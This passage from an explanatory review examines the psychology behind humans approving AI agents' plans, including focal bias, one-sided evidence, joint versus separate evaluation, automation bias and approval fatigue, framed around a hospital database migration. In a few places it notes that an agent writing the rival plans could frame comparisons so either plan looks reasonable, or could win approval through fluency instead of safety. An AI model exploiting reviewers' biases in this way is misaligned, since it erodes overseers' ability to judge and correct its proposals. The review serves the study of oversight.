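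A lone proposal also influences which features a reviewer considers. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*. They gave 171 students a description of four features of a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the researchers took the description away and asked which features matter most when judging any bicycle.

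On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that only the other group had read about. Anyone thinking about bicycles in general could have thought of either set just as easily, so the description itself had changed what seemed important. The gap was widest among students who knew little about bicycles (2.31 against 1.00). It was smaller among the most knowledgeable (2.22 against 1.78) and could easily be due to chance, but there were only 18 students in that group.

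If the agent's plan covers speed, cost and data checks but not how to undo the move, a manager new to such projects may judge it on those three features alone. The plan can then seem excellent because it does well on all of them. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people without expert knowledge judged a camera as favourably and as confidently from a few good features as from many.

A second option can draw attention to what is missing from the first. In another experiment, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues described a car by its price and three good features, either alone or beside a second car with six other good features. People who saw both cars gave less weight to the first car's listed features and judged it less extremely. Thinking about their criteria before reading a description also helped. A manager who saw a staged plan that explained how to go back to the old database would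 therefore be more likely to notice if the plan for the weekend move lacked that explanation, even if the manager then rejected the staged plan.

### Do people's thoughts cause the overrating?

Showing that people overrate an option is easier than showing that selective processing is the cause. In one of the 2004 hotel experiments, participants wrote down their thoughts, and those who devoted a larger share of them to the focal chain rated it more favourably. But they listed their thoughts after rating the chain, so some may have written more about it because they already liked it.

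Posavac, Gaffney and Kardes addressed part of this problem with process tracing, which records what information people examine while they decide. The effect was larger when people processed information more selectively. This is also only a correlation, and someone who already likes an option may choose to look at it more.

Experiments that control people's attention give stronger evidence. Florack and colleagues, a separate group in Vienna, ran three eye-tracking experiments and found that people's preference for a product increased more when they attended to it and neglected others than when they simply looked at it. This supports the claim that neglecting alternatives contributes to the effect, at least for consumer products.

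### When people know they have heard only one side

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) asked students to predict how many of 20 other students, acting as jurors, had sided with the plaintiff in a legal dispute. They compared the predictions with the jurors' actual votes, whereas the hotel experiments had no true value to compare with people's ratings.

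In the first experiment, 137 students considered six disputes based on real cases. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a store manager called the police during a routine visit. One group read a neutral summary and both sides' arguments for every case. The others read only the summary for two cases, the summary and the plaintiff's arguments for two, and the summary and the defendant's arguments for two.

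Brenner and colleagues repeatedly told the second group that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the summary and were fairly predictable, so readers could have worked out much of what the other side would say. Each person gave a best guess and a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number. A narrower range meant greater confidence.

| Arguments read | Average guess (votes for plaintiff out of 20) | Average width of range | Average error (percentage points) |
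|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Plaintiff only | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Defendant only | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

People's guesses favoured whichever side they had read. They were also slightly more confident with one side than with both, although they had less information. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how consistent the available information is, and one side's case contains no contradictions.

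People who had read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate than those who had read both sides, but people who had read only the defendant's arguments were as accurate as those who had read both. The second result may have been luck, because people who had read both sides overestimated the plaintiff's support by 9 percentage points on average, and the defendant's arguments lowered guesses.

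Spoken arguments also swayed people. In another experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors playing the lawyers, with nearly four minutes of argument per side. On average, students guessed that the plaintiff would get 12.6 votes after hearing only the plaintiff's case, 7.7 after only the defendant's and 9.9 after both. Those who heard one side again gave narrower ranges than those who heard both (7.9 against 8.6). Their average error was slightly larger (24 percentage points against 22), but that difference could be due to chance.

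The bias was greatest when the jurors were almost evenly divided and both sides had persuasive arguments. A one-sided case may therefore mislead an overseer most when there are serious arguments against the plan.

One added question greatly reduced the bias. In the last experiment, 149 students each read one side of two cases. Before predicting the vote, half of them said whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Guesses after the plaintiff's arguments were 7.1 votes higher than guesses after the defendant's when students were not asked this question, and 2.7 votes higher when they were. Brenner and colleagues did not report whether the question made the predictions more accurate.

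The students who answered the question expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, rating them 2.8 on average on a scale where 3 meant equally strong. People seem to have overlooked the other side's case until someone asked about it, rather than judged it to be poor. Sixty per cent of these students also said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides, although people in the earlier experiments had been less confident when they saw both sides.

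An agent's plan can be one-sided in a similar way, giving several reasons for the weekend move and none against it. But in a lawsuit, anyone who reads the plaintiff's case knows what the defendant wants. A manager who has never heard of a staged move would find it harder to judge how strong the case for it is, so the same question might help less.

### Tests by other researchers

Independent researchers have found a similar effect, but it is less general than the brand studies suggest. In the 1990s, Yechiel Klar and Eilath Giladi found that people rated anonymous members of a group above the group's average. *Direct-Comparison Judgments* (Windschitl, Conybeare and Krizan, 2008) describes a later study by the same pair, in which people smelled six pleasant soaps, drew one at random and tended to rate it as better than the others. Similar experiments found the effect for songs, healthy foods,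 prestigious occupations and attractive faces.

Windschitl and colleagues, using photographs of hotel rooms, holiday destinations and sofas, also expected people to overrate an option judged alone, but their first three experiments showed the opposite. People rated a single attractive item as worse than the four others in its set. They also preferred to receive one of those four at random rather than the single item, in 85 per cent of choices in the first experiment. The researchers used each item in turn as the single one, so differences in quality cannot explain the preference.

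The researchers traced the difference to timing. In the soap study, people learned which soap to judge only after smelling all six, and then smelled it again. In the first three photograph experiments, people could see from the start which item stood apart. When Windschitl and colleagues waited until people had studied all five items before marking one, the usual effect returned. They then directly controlled what people saw just before judging. The ratings below run from −3 to +3, and positive numbers mean people rated the single item above the other four.

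| Set-up | Students | Attractive sets | Fair sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item apart from the start | 40 | −0.54 | +0.04 |
| Item marked in a row from the start | 40 | −0.35 | −0.22 |
| Item marked after people had studied all five | 87 | +0.22 | −0.27 |
| Single item seen last | 90 in the two groups together | +0.38 | −0.23 |
| The other four seen last | | −0.04 | −0.06 |

A further experiment with 206 students and a wider range of pictures, including athletes and houses, confirmed that timing matters. People overrated good items when they learned late which one to judge, but showed no clear bias when they knew from the start. The +0.22 effect in the table is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

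Reviewing a lone AI plan matches neither set-up. The manager knows from the start which plan to judge, as in the experiments that found no overrating, but sees no rivals. The manager probably also reads the plan last before deciding, and in these experiments coming last favoured the item being judged. The results suggest that a reviewer can avoid overrating a plan when rivals stay in view, and that a plan compared with a whole group of rivals might even be underrated.

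The photograph experiments also raise doubts about what an "above average" rating means. When people learned late which item to judge, they rated it above the other four in a direct comparison. Yet when the same people scored the item and the group separately, they scored the item 0.69 points lower than the group. One explanation is that people give too much weight to the item and too little to the group. *When Good = Better Than Average* considers another, that the effect comes from the response scale. People asked how a pleasant soap compares with five others may simply report that it is pleasant.

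Moore and Small (2007) criticise a statistical argument for the first explanation. When people compare themselves with a group, their comparative ratings correlate strongly with their opinions of themselves and hardly at all with their opinions of the group. Researchers have concluded that people neglect the group, but the same pattern could appear even if people gave the group its proper weight. If everyone estimated the group's average correctly, all their estimates would be the same, so the comparative ratings could not correlate with them.

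The response scale can't easily explain why shoppers took home the detergent they had just rated, or why people chose the focal option when they made real choices in the 2024 experiments. But the group that named the effect ran these experiments, so an independent replication with real choices would be especially useful.

### Poor options look worse

Most of the brand experiments used options that people liked, such as first-class hotels. With poor options, the effect tends to reverse. People rated a randomly drawn unpleasant soap as worse than the other unpleasant soaps. Posavac, Fitzsimons and colleagues describe a similar result for hiring. People who saw four equally good job candidates thought a randomly chosen one was especially likely to get the job, but they judged the chosen one too harshly when all the candidates had equally negative descriptions.

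The effect on choices also depends on how much people already like the option. In one experiment, students rated four fast-food chains and returned later to think carefully about one of them before choosing a coupon. Thinking about their second favourite made them much more likely to choose it, but thinking about their least favourite did not. Selective processing therefore seems to make judgements more extreme in either direction, because people collect good points about an option that looks good and bad points about one that looks bad.

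The hospital manager would likely overrate a plan that makes a good first impression and underrate a clumsy one that would still improve on the old database. Agents usually write fluently, so overrating is probably the more common error, although none of these experiments tested fluent writing.

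## When does a side-by-side comparison reverse the verdict?

An overseer can overrate every plan and still rank the plans correctly. But psychologists have found that people's ranking of two options can also depend on whether they see them together. The ranking reverses when managers who see only the weekend move rate it higher than other managers rate the staged move alone, yet managers who see both prefer the staged move. The manager who approves the weekend move when it is the only proposal and picks the staged move when both are available hasn't reversed a ranking, because that manager never ranked the weekend move above the staged move.

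Bazerman, Loewenstein and Blount (1992) first demonstrated the reversal in *Reversals of preference in allocation decisions*. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over an empty lot between their houses and judged ways of dividing the money at stake. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500.

When participants compared these two settlements, 75 per cent found the unequal one more acceptable, since it paid them $100 more. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71 per cent rated the equal one higher. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review this result and many like it in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. They suggest that people can't easily tell whether $600 is a good settlement without another figure for comparison, but can immediately see that a neighbour is getting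 more than they are.

Bazerman and two other colleagues later proposed instead that people want equal treatment but think they should take the larger sum, and that a direct comparison makes them do what they think they should. Hsee and colleagues accept that this could explain choices between money and fairness. It is less useful for explaining choices between products or job candidates, where it is often unclear which attribute people want and which they think they should want.

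### Attributes that need a reference

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, generalized the first explanation. An attribute is easy to evaluate if a person can tell how good a value is without comparing it with anything, and hard to evaluate otherwise. In separate evaluation, a hard attribute has little influence because people don't know whether its value counts for or against the option. In joint evaluation, they can at least see which option does better on it. The ranking can therefore reverse when one option is better on an easy attribute and the other is better on a hard one.

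Hsee tested this by asking 202 students how much they would pay for a CD changer. One model held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003 per cent. The other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01 per cent. Some students saw both models and others saw only one. All of them learned that a lower rating meant better sound, and some also learned that most models on the market had ratings between 0.002 and 0.012 per cent.

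| What students knew and saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| No range, both models | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one model | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, both models | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, one model | $222 | $177 |

When students weren't told the market range, those who saw one model would pay more for the larger capacity, while those who saw both would pay more for the better sound. Adding a sentence about the range removed this reversal. Among students who saw only the 20-disc model, it cut the average offer from $256 to $177. A statement of what is normal can therefore help people judge an unfamiliar number, as a second option can.

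Knowing the range of possible scores can help people tell scores apart more than knowing the average does. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's academic potential from 0 to 10, based on a score from an exam the students didn't know. With no other information, they gave a score of 1,100 an average rating of 5.1 and a score of 1,400 an average of 5.8. When students knew that the average score was 1,250, the ratings were 4.6 and 6.8, but they still rated 1,100 and 1,200 about the same. When they knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the ratings ranged from 3.0 to 8.3, and students distinguished all four scores tested.

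A number can also be clear and still have almost no effect. In a 1992 survey that Hsee and colleagues describe, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds a year from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

### What a second plan could make visible

None of these experiments used an AI's plan, so applying the hypothesis to the hospital means guessing how managers would behave. A manager can tell from the weekend plan alone whether it is clearly written and, if they have a budget, whether its cost is acceptable. Suppose the plan also states that restoring the old database after a failure would take 14 hours. A manager who has never moved a database can't tell whether that is normal or alarming, but it looks alarming if the staged plan gives a figure of one hour.

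The manager can judge some attributes of the new database by comparing it with the old one. They use the old one every day, so they can tell whether the new one would be faster. But they can't judge restoration time this way, because keeping the old database involves nothing to restore.

A formula shows when the ranking would reverse. Let E be a plan's score on the easy attributes, R its score on the risk of a failed move, and k the share of R's proper weight that the manager gives it. The manager's overall rating of the plan is E + kR. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

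| | E | R | Opinion when seen alone (k = 0.2) | Opinion when seen together (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend move | 8 | 3 | 8.6 | 11 |
| Staged move | 6 | 7 | 7.4 | 13 |

The weekend move leads by 2 on the easy attributes and trails by 4 on risk, so the ranking reverses once k, the weight on risk, exceeds 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. If it trailed by only 1 on risk, the manager would prefer it even with risk at full weight, and seeing the second plan would not change the verdict.

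Research on teaching offers a parallel to fluent writing. In several studies, students rated slick lecturers who said little of substance above duller ones who covered the material in depth. H. W. Marsh suggested in 1984 that students have a standard for how expressive a lecturer is but not for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that students would give content more weight if they compared lectures with more and less of it. Hsee and colleagues note that this closely resembles their own hypothesis, but Marsh was making a prediction, not reporting a result.

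A manager may not mind that a plan lacks an estimate of its chance of failure until they see a second plan that includes one. Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that people avoided gambles with unknown odds when they could compare them with gambles with known odds, but not when they judged each gamble alone.

People who judge a plan on its own can even rate it lower because it offers more. Hsee (1998) asked people what they would pay for sets of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones. People who saw only one set would pay more for the smaller one, while people who saw both would pay more for the larger. By the same logic, a plan that can restore only some clinics' records after a failure might look faulty when seen alone, while a plan that cannot restore anything might look complete.

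Proposers therefore have a reason to care whether a reviewer sees their work alone or beside alternatives. Hsee advises sellers and job candidates to seek comparison if their strengths are hard to evaluate and to avoid it if they are easy to evaluate. Likewise, if users can't judge restoration times, an agent trained to win approval for plans shown alone gains more from clear writing and low cost than from a safer move.

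### When isolation hurts an option

People sometimes rate an option lower when they see it alone. In another of Hsee's experiments, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only the experienced programmer offered $26,800, and those who saw only the one with better grades offered $32,700. Students who saw both offered the experienced programmer $33,200 and the other $31,200.

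The $2,000 gap in joint evaluation could be due to chance, but the reversal as a whole is too large for that. Most of it came from the experienced candidate, whose offer was $6,400 lower in separate evaluation, while the other candidate's was $1,500 higher. In this case, evaluating candidates separately mainly caused people to undervalue a candidate whose strength they couldn't judge.

Even when the ranking stays the same, comparison can raise or lower people's opinion of both options. In *Will Products Look More Attractive When Presented Separately or Together?*, Hsee and Leclerc (1998) studied pairs of products of similar overall quality. Across six experiments, good products looked better when people saw them separately, and poor products looked better when people saw them together.

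According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, the pattern arises because people who see one product compare it with a "natural" reference, such as the average product of its kind, while people who see two rely more on comparing them with each other. A free holiday in Paris sounds excellent by itself, but when it is offered beside a free holiday in Hawaii, people notice that Paris has no beach and Hawaii has no Eiffel Tower.

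Suppose a typical plan for moving a database scores 50. Two good plans that score 70 and 68 look 20 and 18 points better than the typical plan when managers see them separately. If managers see them side by side and compare them only with each other, one looks 2 points better and the other 2 points worse. Two poor plans that score 30 and 28 look 20 and 22 points worse than the typical plan when seen separately, but side by side, one again looks 2 points better and the other 2 points worse. Real people wouldn't ignore the typical plan completely, so the shift would be smaller.

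This fits the findings that people overrate a well-liked hotel chain they judge alone and judge a weak job candidate too harshly. Posavac and colleagues think this happens because people collect support for their first impression, while Hsee and Leclerc think it happens because the reference point changes. Both causes could affect the same decision.

The pattern with poor products is more worrying for an overseer. Chicago Booth reports that the researchers advise a company with two worse-than-average cameras to launch them together. If an agent's two best plans for replacing a database are both worse than keeping the old one, showing them side by side might make each look more acceptable, at least if the manager pays less attention to keeping the old one while comparing them. The manager would then be more likely to approve a plan that the hospital should reject.

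People can also hesitate simply because they have only one option. In the laboratory studies in *Single-Option Aversion*, Mochon (2013) found that consumers who faced a single option had a stronger desire to keep searching, so they could be more likely to choose a product when its competitors were also on offer.

This seems to conflict with the detergent experiment, in which shoppers favoured the brand they had just rated. But a person can think highly of an option and still want to look further before accepting it. The detergent shoppers were choosing from a fixed set of brands, whereas a consumer who sees only one option can put off buying. Mochon found that single-option aversion depends on the desire to search, so it should protect a manager most when it is easy to ask the agent for another plan, and least when a deadline is close or the manager assumes that the agent has already searched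 for alternatives.

Mochon's results also suggest that the effect does not come from the information in the extra options. If so, a second plan could make a manager more comfortable approving the first without making the manager better at judging it.

### Several options, one at a time

An agent can also offer plans one at a time, with a new one each time the manager says no. In *Eternal Quest for the Best*, Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013) compared this with showing all the options at once. At a wine tasting, 129 students and staff from Stanford's business school tried four red wines and chose one to receive as a free bottle. A wine expert had selected wines of similar quality and price.

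One group tasted all four wines together. Another tasted them one at a time and could choose any of them at the end. A third had to accept or reject each wine for good before trying the next. Just before people left, the researchers offered to exchange each person's bottle for one of the other three wines or a fifth they couldn't taste.

| How people tasted the wines | Kept their choice | Hope for a better option while choosing (1 to 7) |
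|---|---|---|
| All at once | 84% | 3.6 |
| One at a time, free to go back | 65% | 5.1 |
| One at a time, no going back | 40% | 5.5 |

People who tasted the wines one at a time were more willing to give up their choice, usually for the wine they had never tried. But Mogilner and colleagues found no reliable difference in which wines the groups had first chosen. The experiment therefore measured commitment to a choice. It provides little evidence about the quality of the choice, since no wine was clearly worse than the others.

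An experiment with 87 people choosing chocolates suggests why commitment fell. Among people remembering a two-digit number, 26 per cent of those who saw the chocolates one at a time kept their choice, compared with 75 per cent of those who saw them together. Among people remembering ten digits, 70 per cent of those who saw them one at a time kept their choice, compared with 71 per cent of those who saw them together. Mogilner and colleagues conclude that people need spare attention to imagine something better.

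In the hotel experiments, an extra mental task stopped people from overrating the chain they were judging. The two results may fit together if people use their spare attention for whatever the situation suggests. They build a case for a hotel chain when it is the only one to judge, and they imagine a better chocolate when more are to come. If that is right, a manager who expects a second plan will be harder to satisfy with the first. The manager may also keep asking for more plans after the likely improvement is no longer worth the time it takes to read another.

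### Which verdict is better?

Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, could test which way of judging works better because their task had a measurable result. First, 180 people did two rounds of either adding numbers or finding words in a grid. Other participants then acted as employers and earned $1 for each correct answer their chosen worker gave in the second round.

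Employers knew each candidate's gender and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. Some saw one candidate and could accept that person or take someone at random from the pool, which resembles deciding whether to approve a lone proposal when the fallback is known. Others saw a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 10 and the other 9, and could choose either of them or take a random person.

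First-round scores, but not gender, predicted second-round scores. In the arithmetic task, 65 per cent of employers who saw only a man with a score of 9 accepted him, while 44 per cent of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 accepted her. When employers saw these two candidates together, 3 per cent chose the man and 57 per cent chose the woman.

Across both tasks, about 51 per cent of employers accepted the below-average candidate in separate evaluation, compared with about 8 per cent in joint evaluation. The joint-evaluation group had three options instead of two, which would have lowered the figure from 50 to 33 per cent if employers had picked at random. The extra option therefore explains only part of the drop.

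Evaluability can't fully explain these results. Employers who saw one candidate knew the average and could tell that 9 was below it, but about half still accepted the candidate. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparison encourages more careful reasoning, or that a second candidate gives employers more evidence against a stereotype. A hospital that tells its managers the normal restoration time may therefore get less benefit than the CD changer experiment implies.

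The experiment also didn't test cases where every option is worse than the fallback, because each pair included someone as good as the pool's average. And the candidates differed on only two things that mattered to employers, while plans differ on dozens.

Comparison can cause mistakes of its own when the options have more attributes. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often choose between options side by side but then experience only the one they chose. Hsee and colleagues illustrate the problem with two loudspeakers, one of which is ugly but sounds slightly better. In the shop, a customer hears the difference and buys the ugly one. At home, the customer has nothing to compare the sound with but sees the ugly speaker every day.

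A manager could make the same mistake when comparing two plans that would restore the old database in 20 and 25 minutes. The five-minute difference is easy to see and might decide the choice, even if no patient would notice it. The AI judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study may have made the same mistake over differences in style.

Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option, and that separate evaluation may be better for enjoying the result. By that rule, the hospital should compare the plans, because a cancelled appointment harms a patient whether or not anyone knows how the other plan would have turned out. The manager still has to convert each difference between the plans into something like lost appointments, so that a difference of five minutes doesn't get too much weight.

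Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable and that the right one depends on the goal, such as preventing discrimination or increasing consumers' welfare. Sunstein thinks joint evaluation is often better in law and policy, but warns that others can manipulate people in both modes. In the hospital example, a restoration time of 14 hours looks bad beside one hour and good beside 40, so an agent that writes both plans can make either one look reasonable. Sunstein would prefer a "global" evaluation of the full range of relevant options, but acknowledges that this is often not feasible.

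An outside standard is an easier substitute. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies of how the immediate context affects decisions. Context had less influence when people put a price on an option than when they chose between options, which the researchers attribute to people thinking of market prices. Likewise, a manager who had to estimate the cost of a failed weekend move from records of earlier moves at other hospitals might depend less on whichever rival proposal the agent provided.

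## Do reviewers check less when the proposal comes from an AI?

In the experiments on separate and joint evaluation, people judged job candidates, wines and CD changers that no machine had recommended. The hospital manager knows that an AI agent proposed the weekend move, which may affect how carefully they check it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable to people who had only the instruments. Those without the aid did better at monitoring. People with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted them.

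Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. The manager would make an error of commission by accepting the agent's claim that every record fits the new database, when a small sample of records would show that some don't. It would be an error of omission if the plan never mentioned repeat bookings and the manager didn't think to ask about them.

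*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 argument that such lapses come from how people divide their attention. On this view, a busy manager may check a usually reliable agent less without ever deciding to trust it. The 2026 paper adds that language models also give fluent explanations, which make their advice seem more credible.

### Separating the machine from the missing alternative

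A manager who approves a bad plan may have trusted the machine too much, or may have overrated the only option in view. To tell these apart, a researcher could give the same faulty plan to four randomly assigned groups, and vary only the stated author and whether a rival plan appears beside it. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Stated author | Approve the faulty plan when it is alone | Approve it when a rival is in view |
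|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 60% | 35% |
| Human colleague | 45% | 20% |

In this example, naming an AI as the author raises approval by 15 percentage points whether or not reviewers see a rival proposal, and removing the rival raises it by 25 points whichever author is named. If approval were 20 per cent for both authors when a rival was shown, the rival would also have removed the effect of the AI label. The researcher should also record whether reviewers find the fault, because approvals alone don't show how carefully they checked.

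None of the studies below includes all four groups. Most have no human author for comparison, so they can show that people accept wrong AI advice but not that people accept it because it comes from an AI.

One experiment compared AI and human sources but did not vary the number of options. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products. Participants read each product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product after each step.

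Overall, the AI summaries were no more influential than the reviews, and when the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. But the summaries influenced people more when they were read first, while order made little difference to the reviews' influence. Participants tended to underestimate how much the summaries had affected them. The summaries and reviews differed in wording as well as source, so these results don't isolate the effect of the AI label. They do suggest that an AI's account matters most when it comes first, as an agent's plan usually does.

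### Checking that makes people surer of a wrong answer

People can check an AI's wrong answer at length and become more confident in it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

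Each participant did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question. Afterwards, they were on average more confident in the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect errors. But they ended up about 74 per cent accurate, no better than if they had accepted every answer without checking.

Participants' notes help explain this. Many treated finding no evidence against the AI's answer as evidence for it. One person concluded that the AI must be right because nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A manager could make the same mistake after a search shows that many hospitals have moved databases over a weekend, which is little evidence that this plan would work.

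Half the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research and help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy. Experts examined the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39 per cent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The pattern may not depend on the source being an AI, since people might respond the same way to a human adviser who was usually right.

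In an earlier experiment, which the 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* describes more fully, they also tried showing people both sides. Each of 192 people answered four questions after talking to a chatbot. Half first read a one-turn debate, with one AI-written argument for each answer. The AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who read the debate were right 73 per cent of the time and those who didn't were right 69 per cent of the time, but the debate made no reliable difference to how much people's accuracy improved.

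Reading both arguments made people less willing to follow the AI. Someone who started out 50 per cent confident in the AI's answer would, on average, end up about 74 per cent confident after reading the debate, and 83 per cent without it. People who read the debate were more accurate on questions the AI got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. They were not more accurate across all the questions, because extra doubt about an AI that is usually right also leads people to reject correct answers. A one-turn debate is a weak version of the method, since neither side can reply to the other.

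### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors can judge an AI's diagnosis better than freelancers can judge Lojban, but wrong advice still affects them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing clinicians visual explanations of the recommendations did not solve the problem.

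The effect seems to depend on how much a doctor trusts the AI at that moment. In an experiment reported in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 cases each. For each case, they chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. The AI was right about 71 per cent of the time, and the doctors were right 74 per cent of the time without it.

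Doctors who had disagreed with the AI when it was wrong switched to its diagnosis in 26 per cent of cases if their trust was high and in 8 per cent if it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason did not assign these levels of trust at random, so other differences between the doctors may explain part of the gap. The doctors had also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, whereas the hospital manager has no plan to compare with the agent's, which probably makes it harder for the manager to disagree.

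Evidence attached to an answer can make doctors accept it more readily whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors were 70.8 per cent accurate alone and 82.6 per cent accurate with help from a language model. When doctors judged that a citation supported the model's answer, their adoption of correct advice rose from 34 to 77 per cent, but their resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92 to 35 per cent. They may have judged citations more kindly when they already agreed with the answer. Even so, reviewers could make the same mistake with plans that cite documents they won't read closely.

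A trial in lung pathology found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI assistance. The assistance made 32 of them less accurate, and pathologists clearly adopted the AI's mistake in only 12 of those, or 0.2 per cent of all the diagnoses.

This figure is low partly because the AI was rarely wrong. It made only 120 errors, and pathologists adopted a harmful mistake in about one in ten of the cases where they could have. The trial is still encouraging, because it shows that specialists who can examine the evidence directly often catch an AI's errors. A manager can't check the weekend move this way, because the bookings that would show whether it worked won't be known until next Monday.

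### Reasons that persuade either way

Some of the mistakes people make with AI advice are ones they would have made without it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured this by including a condition with no AI. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. An AI gave the right verdict in 80 per cent of cases. The table shows how often people were wrong, depending on whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong for that item:

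| What people saw | Tutors, AI wrong | Others, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Others, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| AI's verdict | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| AI's verdict and written reasons | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |

Even without advice, people misjudged more than half of the items that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict added 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 points to the other group's. Without the no-advice results in the first row, researchers could easily have blamed the AI for all the errors.

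Written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong, and had no reliable effect on overall accuracy. People also took longer when given reasons, about 10 to 12 seconds an item instead of 6 or 7, so spending more time on an AI's proposal doesn't necessarily mean checking it better.

The tutors rejected more wrong advice than the other group did, but also more correct advice, so they were slightly less accurate overall. Neither group matched the AI's accuracy of 80 per cent. Chen and colleagues presented the tutors as experts, but without the AI the tutors had been no better at this task than the other group, so they may have been overconfident.

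### Overreliance over time

A manager who reviews an agent's plans every week may check them less as the months pass. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their own research on people who receive complete recommendations from an AI. With repeated use, people relied on the AI too much, accepting more of its wrong output. Fatigue can't fully explain this, because overreliance also grew when people used the AI in short sessions spread over a longer period.

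In two other studies, people could often tell when to rely on the AI for easy decisions, but they were much more overreliant on it for difficult ones. Zhang and Reicherts explain that a recommendation does little to help people understand a difficult decision, so those who are unsure have little choice but to accept it. This is a problem for oversight because people most want an AI's help with difficult decisions.

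The researchers also interviewed airline pilots about using AI in the cockpit. The pilots said they wouldn't trust it blindly, but they also rejected checking every recommendation. Zhang and Reicherts prefer tools that support a person's reasoning before suggesting an answer. Their evidence doesn't show whether people would also rely too much on a human adviser who gave complete recommendations week after week.

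### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which usually concern a single command. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

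A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the rest, an approval rate of 97 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but catches only about one of the dangerous ones. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent could mean that users became less careful or that the agent improved.

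The rate also leaves out requests that never reach a person. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of the company's data, which found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have replaced routine approval with another form of supervision.

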